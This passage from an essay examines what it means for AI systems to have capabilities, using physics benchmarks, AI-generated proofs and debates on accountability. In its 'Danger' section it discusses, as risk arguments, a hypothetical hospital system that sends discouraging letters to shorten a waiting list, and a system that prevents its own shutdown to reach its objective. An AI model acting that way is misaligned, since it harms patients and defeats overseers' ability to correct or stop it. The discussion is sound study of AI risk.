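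So far Rosenbloom has worked from existing definitions and his own judgement and hasn't formally consulted the people who disagree, so they may not accept his essences. An essence is also only a necessary condition. If everybody accepts that intelligence requires adaptivity, they should agree that a system which can't adapt isn't intelligent, but a system that adapts superbly may still lack something else a critic thinks is necessary. Essential analysis can therefore show people where they disagree, but it won't give them a test that a machine could pass to everyone's satisfaction.

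### What it is to have a capability

The word "can" also needs defining. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", in a sense of trying that doesn't require a will. More exactly, there must be some background conditions in which, across suitable questions, the model's output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that the model is aiming at the task.

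Each part of this definition guards against a different mistake. Their example is Kevin, who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

- *Reliably* excludes luck. Kevin may get one vase right by guessing.
- *Some background conditions* allows for failures that have nothing to do with the ability. Kevin doesn't lose his eye for vases when somebody dims the lights, and a model may be able to add even if one way of wording the question confuses it.
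- *Aiming at the task* excludes coincidence. Kevin may sort a hundred vases perfectly because he has memorised those particular vases, or because the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones.

Testers can check whether a right answer is a coincidence by altering the question. Suppose someone tells a model to answer 57 whatever they ask, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model isn't adding. A model that was adding would change its answer if 23 were changed to 24, but not if the question were reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". Harding and Sharadin also give the real case of BERT, a language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. It did much worse on examples for which those rules gave the wrong answer.

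They accept that no behavioural test may be able to separate "genuine" understanding of meaning from mere sensitivity to which words occur together.

Harding and Sharadin's definition is generous to the model in two ways. First, the tester sets aside answers on which the model wasn't trying. If a model attempts only 20 of 100 questions, wanders off the subject on the rest, and gets 19 right, it succeeds on 95% of the questions it tries but 19% of all the questions. They warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts, but a customer who has paid for 100 answers needs to know the 19% figure. Second, the definition refers to "some background conditions", which may include a prompt that only an expert would think of.

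A capability claim should therefore include the conditions of the test. Chen and colleagues recommend first specifying the system, since a type of network, a trained model, a model with tools and a model working with a person may differ in what they can do. The claim should also state effort and cost. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of end-to-end physics research, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 1.73 hours and $26.91 at its highest effort setting, compared with 1.24 hours and $19.21 at the next setting down. At the highest setting, half the runs cost about $15 or less, but one in 20 cost more than $90.

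*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. On this definition, a single wrong answer doesn't show that a capability is missing.

### Horizons, levels, bets and joint tests

The research group METR compares AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. It estimates how long each task takes skilled people and fits a curve to the system's results. Suppose a system completes half of the tasks that take people eight hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the length doubles (the figures are invented). Its odds are then 2 to 1 (67%) at four hours and 4 to 1 (80%) at two hours. One person may say that the system can do eight-hour tasks and another that it can do only two-hour tasks, even though they disagree only about how reliable it has to be.

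A *time horizon* of this kind is a good answer to the claim that a system can manage only quick jobs. But it depends on which tasks METR chose, and most of them involve software. It also depends on whose time is measured, since a problem that takes a specialist a day may take someone from a neighbouring field a week.

An argument about whether a machine can *really* translate can also be put as one about how well it translates. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems against adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median such adult, an "expert" system matches the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" system matches the top 1%. But a grade doesn't show what kinds of errors a system makes. A system might translate better than 90% of professionals on average and still change a dose of 1.5 milligrams to 15 in one leaflet out of a thousand.

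A bet can show whether two people disagree and by how much. If one gives a system a 70% chance of passing a test by a certain date and the other gives it 20%, the second could sell the first a 45p ticket that pays £1 if the system passes. Each would expect to gain 25p. If no price suits both of them, they may not disagree about the capability, or they may just dislike gambling. The result won't show whether the winner had a good reason for their forecast. People could also dispute the result if the terms are vague, which could happen with the bet between Marcus and Brundage because it includes writing books of Pulitzer Prize standard.

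The two sides can instead design a test together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Each side says beforehand what it expects, so it is harder, though not impossible, for the loser to complain that the test was unfair. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness took part in such a test, and neither side gave up its theory even though the results, published in 2025, went against some predictions of each.

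A jointly designed test may also turn out too easy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that records of how models worked through such tests still contained useful information about the models' capabilities. In some subjects, this information was in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages. It would be sensible for both sides to agree in advance to keep those records.

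### Deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test for a system that is supposed to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Its developers would train it only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

The test has the advantage that we already know what a correct answer must imply. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory couldn't account for about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). According to general relativity, the extra turning in each orbit, in radians, is

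6π*GM* / (*ac*²(1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives the missing 43. The bending of starlight by the Sun provides another check. Einstein's own estimate in 1911 was only about half of what his finished theory implies, so a system that merely repeated the best work of that year would fail.

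Someone still has to decide what counts as deriving the theory. Asking the system for a theory in which mass curves space and time gives away the main idea, but asking it why Mercury's orbit turns does not. The rules should also limit the number of attempts and specify who chooses among them, because a physicist who picks the right theory out of 10,000 has done part of the work. Later knowledge could also leak into the training text, for example through a modern preface to an old textbook. The developers could check for leaks by asking the system about the sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912, which should be absent from that text.

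If a system passed under strict rules, it would be very hard to argue that machines can't make major theoretical discoveries. A failure would be much weaker evidence that they can't, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory, and there may not be enough text from before 1912 to train a strong model. It would therefore be unreasonable to require a pass before agreeing that a system can do physics.

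### "It doesn't understand physics"

Most people who say that an AI system doesn't understand physics mean something more ordinary. Without the word "understand", critics might say that the system can't do new calculations, or that it doesn't notice when a familiar formula stops applying. They might also say that it can't recognise a faulty problem, work out an unfamiliar law from data, or tell which questions are worth asking. Each complaint denies a testable claim about capability.

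*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these abilities with 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had published the answers. A leading expert in the right field could typically solve one in about a day or less. AI agents worked on the problems without hints, usually for up to eight hours each. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and programming tools, at an average cost of about $2.33, and 46 without web search.

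Luck is a poor explanation of this result. A system that solves only 80% of such problems would get at least 49 out of 50 right about once in 5,000 attempts. But a system that solves 95% would do so more than a quarter of the time, so we can't tell from a single run whether the true figure is 95% or 99%. Chandra and colleagues also can't rule out leaked answers, because some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems. They initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong and then found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions.

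Astra's 98% can't be compared with the 90.4% it scored on the university-level questions in *Physics* (2025), because the two tests have different questions and marking. The gap therefore doesn't show that student physics is harder for Astra than research physics.

The table restates the critic's five complaints as capability claims. The conditions and pass marks are suggestions, except for the conditions in the first row, which follow the actual test.

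| The system can … | Conditions and pass mark | Evidence from Chandra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| carry out new research calculations | 50 unpublished problems, with web search and programming tools but no hints; 45 right | Strong: Astra got 49 |
| notice when a familiar formula stops applying | 50 published problems, each paired with a version that changes one physical assumption; both right in 45 pairs | Some: many problems are altered versions of published ones |
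| recognise a faulty problem | 50 sound problems mixed with 50 that are impossible or incomplete; 45 of each identified | Very little: all the problems were meant to be solvable |
| work out an unfamiliar law from data | 20 simulated worlds with invented laws and 30 experiments in each; accurate predictions of new results in 16 worlds | Very little: one related problem, which no agent solved |
| choose questions worth pursuing | 30 of its questions paired with 30 from physicists; a panel that doesn't know the source prefers the system's in at least 15 pairs | No measurement, only the researchers' impressions |

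The first row supports a narrower claim than "it can do physics research", because Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" ones, in which a physicist extends an existing result by known techniques. Such problems are still a large part of physics research, and a critic who expected Astra to fail at them was wrong. The results without web search suggest that Astra has memorised much of the literature, but it can't simply have recalled answers the literature didn't contain.

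The weaker systems provide the most useful evidence on the second claim. One problem adapts a published calculation about black strings, which are stretched-out relatives of black holes, from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had access to the paper and still used its five-dimensional formulas, whereas Astra got the right answer. Harding and Sharadin recommend this kind of alteration. But the agents didn't attempt the original version, so we can't tell how often the alteration caused a failure.

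Without web search, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible, so the critic has reason to insist on the third test. Its only failure with web search is relevant to the fourth test. In that problem, Astra was given a curve and had to find an equation that would produce it, which meant working backwards from the data to the law. Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the wording. One such failure doesn't establish a general weakness, but it is a good reason to set more problems of this kind.

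The last claim matters most to working physicists, who have to find a promising question before they have anything to calculate. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents aren't good at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when they get stuck, and the problems they invent focus on details that people find dull. *PHYRD* (2026) tests models on reproducing and extending research in theoretical physics, which covers more of the process than a single calculation does, but the model still works on a task that someone has set. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on most of the "Discover" tasks but only two out of six on one in high-energy physics.

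Frank's forecast that AI will do much less for the rest of science depends mainly on the last two claims. Astra's 49 correct answers therefore don't refute it, but they remove one possible reason for it, since the system calculates reliably well beyond pure mathematics. A fair test of the last claim would also have to allow for the panel's taste, because experts may mark down an original question for being unfamiliar. The two sides could publish all 60 questions without saying who or what wrote them, wait three years, and count how many from each source other physicists had taken up.

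## What can the denial be a good objection to, if not capability?

Suppose an AI system passes all five of those tests and the critic still says it doesn't understand physics. The critic can hardly be objecting to what the system can do, but may have good reasons not to want it to run a reactor, sign a safety report or take over physics from physicists. Those reasons depend on properties other than capability, and "intelligence" is seldom the right word for those properties.

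### Danger

A virus has no intelligence and can still be dangerous, so warnings about AI can't all be dismissed, as they sometimes are, by saying that the machine isn't really intelligent. That argument is more plausible against one particular warning, that a machine might pursue a goal so effectively that people couldn't stop it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that no program could be smart enough to invent ways of subverting human society, in pursuit of goals people had set it, without understanding how it was causing those people problems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), that a program might predict the problems and still not treat them as a reason to stop. Suppose a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system finds that sending discouraging letters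 makes patients give up their places. It may correctly forecast how many of them will go untreated, but if its objective counts only the names on the list, the forecast gives it no reason not to send the letters. Brooks could insist, perhaps rightly, that such a system doesn't really understand illness, but the patients would still go untreated.

Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker offer a different reassurance, that machines won't have desires such as self-preservation unless engineers build them in. Russell answers that a machine doesn't need to want to live. If it can predict that being switched off will make it fail at its objective, then preventing that is a useful step towards the objective. He goes too far in saying that machines will acquire such subgoals whatever objective we give them. A chess program has an objective, but it considers only moves on the board, so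 it never tries to stop anyone from switching it off. Russell's argument applies to systems that plan ahead in the real world and can interfere with the switch.

The usual arguments about risk don't require real goals or real understanding. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software supplies the goals, and an accident doesn't require any. For people to lose control of a system, it does have to keep working towards an outcome and find another route when they block the first. But it doesn't have to really want the outcome, and a quasi-goal, to extend Chalmers's term, would be enough. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell as saying that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Experience would matter to a different worry, that people might harm the machine.

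People who deny that machines think can therefore take the danger seriously. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, denies that AI can think but says that the possibility of it threatening humanity's survival "demands serious attention". It describes misuse by malicious people as more pressing.

How dangerous a system is depends on what it can bring about and what it is steering towards, and "intelligence" isn't a very good word for that. The writer Kevin Kelly has argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do. By Kelly's reasoning, it would be meaningless to call us smarter than chimpanzees, but we are still a danger to them.

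A critic who says that a system has no goals may mean that it soon loses track of what it is doing. That objection is relevant, but it is about capability, and someone could test it by blocking the system's first plan. Poor performance can also be a reason for more concern, as with a drone that can't reliably tell an ambulance from an army lorry. People make the opposite mistake when they hear that a system has resisted a shutdown and conclude that it must be afraid.

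### Relying on an answer

Rapaport thinks that whether a chatbot passes a Turing test is irrelevant to the problems that arise when people take its output at face value. Someone who accepts the AI-written summary above Google's search results without asking where the information came from treats it like a reply from a knowledgeable person. They can do this without any view about whether the program is intelligent.

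A knowledgeable person usually offers more than an answer. If a pharmacist tells you two medicines are safe together, you can ask her why, she may ring you if she later finds she was wrong, and she could lose her licence for carelessness. A program may be able to explain its answer and even send a correction, but it can't lose a licence for carelessness.

Much of that licence's value is as evidence, because a pharmacist with a career at stake has probably checked. Good test results can provide evidence too, as they do for a thermometer, which can't be held responsible for its readings either. A measured error rate can therefore justify relying on a system, but only if it applies to the case at hand. Suppose a program that checks medicines is wrong for 1% of patients, and all its errors concern the 2% who have kidney disease. It is then wrong for half of those patients, so a patient with kidney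 disease who relies on the 1% figure is making a serious mistake. An explanation would help, since a patient who reads that the program assumed healthy kidneys can see that its answer doesn't apply.

The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes a sensible way to use models without simply trusting what they say. When one model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically. Their objections often save time, but their agreement doesn't establish that the argument is correct, because their errors aren't independent. Suppose each of three models misses a certain kind of mistake 10% of the time. All three would miss it in only 1 case in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but in 1 case in 10 if they all missed it in the same cases, which is no better than using one model.

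Even a very low error rate doesn't help the patient who gets a wrong answer. She may want compensation, and someone who is obliged to explain what went wrong. If she says beforehand that she doesn't trust the program because it doesn't understand medicine, its developer may reply that it makes fewer mistakes than pharmacists do. That is a good reply if she is afraid of mistakes, but she still won't know who will be accountable for them. She would do better to ask that directly. A lack of accountability is also no evidence that the program makes many mistakes.

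### Responsibility and human dignity

The Vatican denies that AI can think, largely out of concern for responsibility and human dignity. It concedes, for example, that AI can surpass people in fields such as medical diagnosis and can find solutions its programmers didn't foresee. But it says that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". A footnote adds that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". This argument is essentialist because no performance could change its conclusion.

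The Vatican worries that if people compare human intelligence too closely with AI, they will begin to value one another for the work they can do. It holds that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, and remains intact in someone who is unconscious or too ill to use their abilities. This view is appealing, but it doesn't require denying that AI understands. If human worth doesn't depend on ability, a machine that could think wouldn't reduce it.

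Experiments on dehumanization give some support to the worry about how people will behave, since people who saw a humanlike mind in a machine then treated real people worse. That is a reason to describe machines carefully, but not evidence that they can't think. The Vatican also uses "functionalist" both for a theory of the mind and for the habit of valuing people by their work, but someone who holds the theory can still believe that an unconscious patient matters as much as anyone else.

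The Vatican says that only a human being is truly a moral agent, who decides freely and accepts the consequences. Responsibility depends on accountability rather than intelligence. Accountability depends partly on what someone can do, such as explain a decision, and partly on the standing that other people give them. A clever eight-year-old may beat every adult at chess but can't sign a mortgage. A company can sign one, and a court can fine it, though few people think that a company has a mind. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but bears no moral responsibility. The term is useful because it describes what the system does without suggesting that anyone can blame it.

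Someone who says that a machine can't make moral decisions may mean that it would decide badly or that nobody could hold it responsible. The Vatican says that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and quotes Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The word "ever" suggests that the objection would stand even if such a weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A manufacturer who replies with accuracy figures has mistaken the objection for a claim about capability, and still hasn't explained who would stand trial for a massacre.

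Keeping a person responsible for decisions can lead to more errors. The Vatican says that doctors should never delegate decisions about treatment to AI. Suppose a system chooses the wrong dose for two patients in 1,000, and doctors working without it do so for five. If doctors must make every choice themselves, three more patients in 1,000 will get the wrong dose. Someone might accept these extra errors for the sake of accountability, but should acknowledge them. Asking a doctor to approve each of the system's choices may not achieve much, because a doctor who approves 200 an hour has 18 seconds for each.

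A hospital could instead make a named doctor answerable for deciding to use the system and for monitoring its results. The Vatican's rule about treatment forbids this arrangement, but its principle that people are responsible for the power they delegate seems to support it. Responsibility is also unclear in law. Stepan Nesterov (2026) notes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that it is still largely unresolved whether the creators of an AI driver are responsible when its car kills someone.

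Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers. The comparison is apt because people could ask what factory owners owed their workers without a theory of whether machines could think.

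### Proofs that few people understand

Mathematicians spent much of autumn 2026 discussing proofs that were correct but taught them little. James Weatherall and Jesse Wolfson (2026) had already distinguished a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value. In their terms, a proof is formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and it has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play in mathematical practice. A formally correct proof can therefore have very little epistemic value.

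The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released only the Lean code, with no paper to explain it. He first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then said he had been joking and the true figure was 60,000. He said he would bet that most of it was unnecessary.

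De Toffoli and Duede explain why this troubles mathematicians who don't doubt the result. A proof normally gives its readers reasons of their own to believe a theorem. In practice mathematicians trust one another a great deal, but in principle any of them could check the argument alone. With the Lean proof, a reader has to trust the software and the people who examined it. That trust is well placed, but the reader still doesn't learn why the theorem is true.

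The complaint here is about a lack of explanation. It would have been the same if a human mathematician had posted the same 17 million lines, and a clear 50-page account of the main ideas would answer most of it, whoever or whatever wrote the account.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work later caused by code that works now but is hard to change. Stan Letovsky (2026) also compares mathematics to software in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*. Letovsky, whose doctoral thesis in the 1980s studied programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software, hopes that lessons about what makes programs comprehensible will carry over to proofs.

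"Inseparable" is too strong. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and they can now drop the "if" without reading the new proof. Nesterov observes that people already use chess programs even though no one can extract the programs' insight into the game from the numbers inside them. Cohn's argument is stronger when the task is to choose the next question or adapt a method to a different problem. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could do many things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless we are happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas too. Cohn's argument doesn't settle whether models can apply ideas that no person understands, which is a question about capability.

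*On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) proposes defining a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of mathematics. On that definition, a machine could prove every open conjecture without doing a mathematician's job. Ng takes the idea from an essay that William Thurston published more than 30 years ago, so it wasn't a response to machines meeting an earlier standard. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes the same essay, in which Thurston measures success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly". The definition is a reasonable account of what mathematicians are for, but it isn't evidence that machines can't prove theorems.

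Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess. That fear is reasonable if the aim is to learn which statements are true, but if the aim is for people to understand why they are true, much of the work remains after a machine produces a proof. A mathematician who calls such a proof empty can accept that it is correct and still object that it doesn't give people this understanding. Readers who mistake the objection for doubt may reply that Lean has checked every step, but that doesn't answer it.

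This complaint is close to a claim about capability, that AI systems can't explain their proofs well enough for people to learn from them. Number theorists could test that claim by reading a model's explanation of a new proof, then trying to prove a related theorem without the explanation or the model. If they did as well as colleagues who had learned the method from a person, they would have the understanding they wanted, whether or not the model had any.
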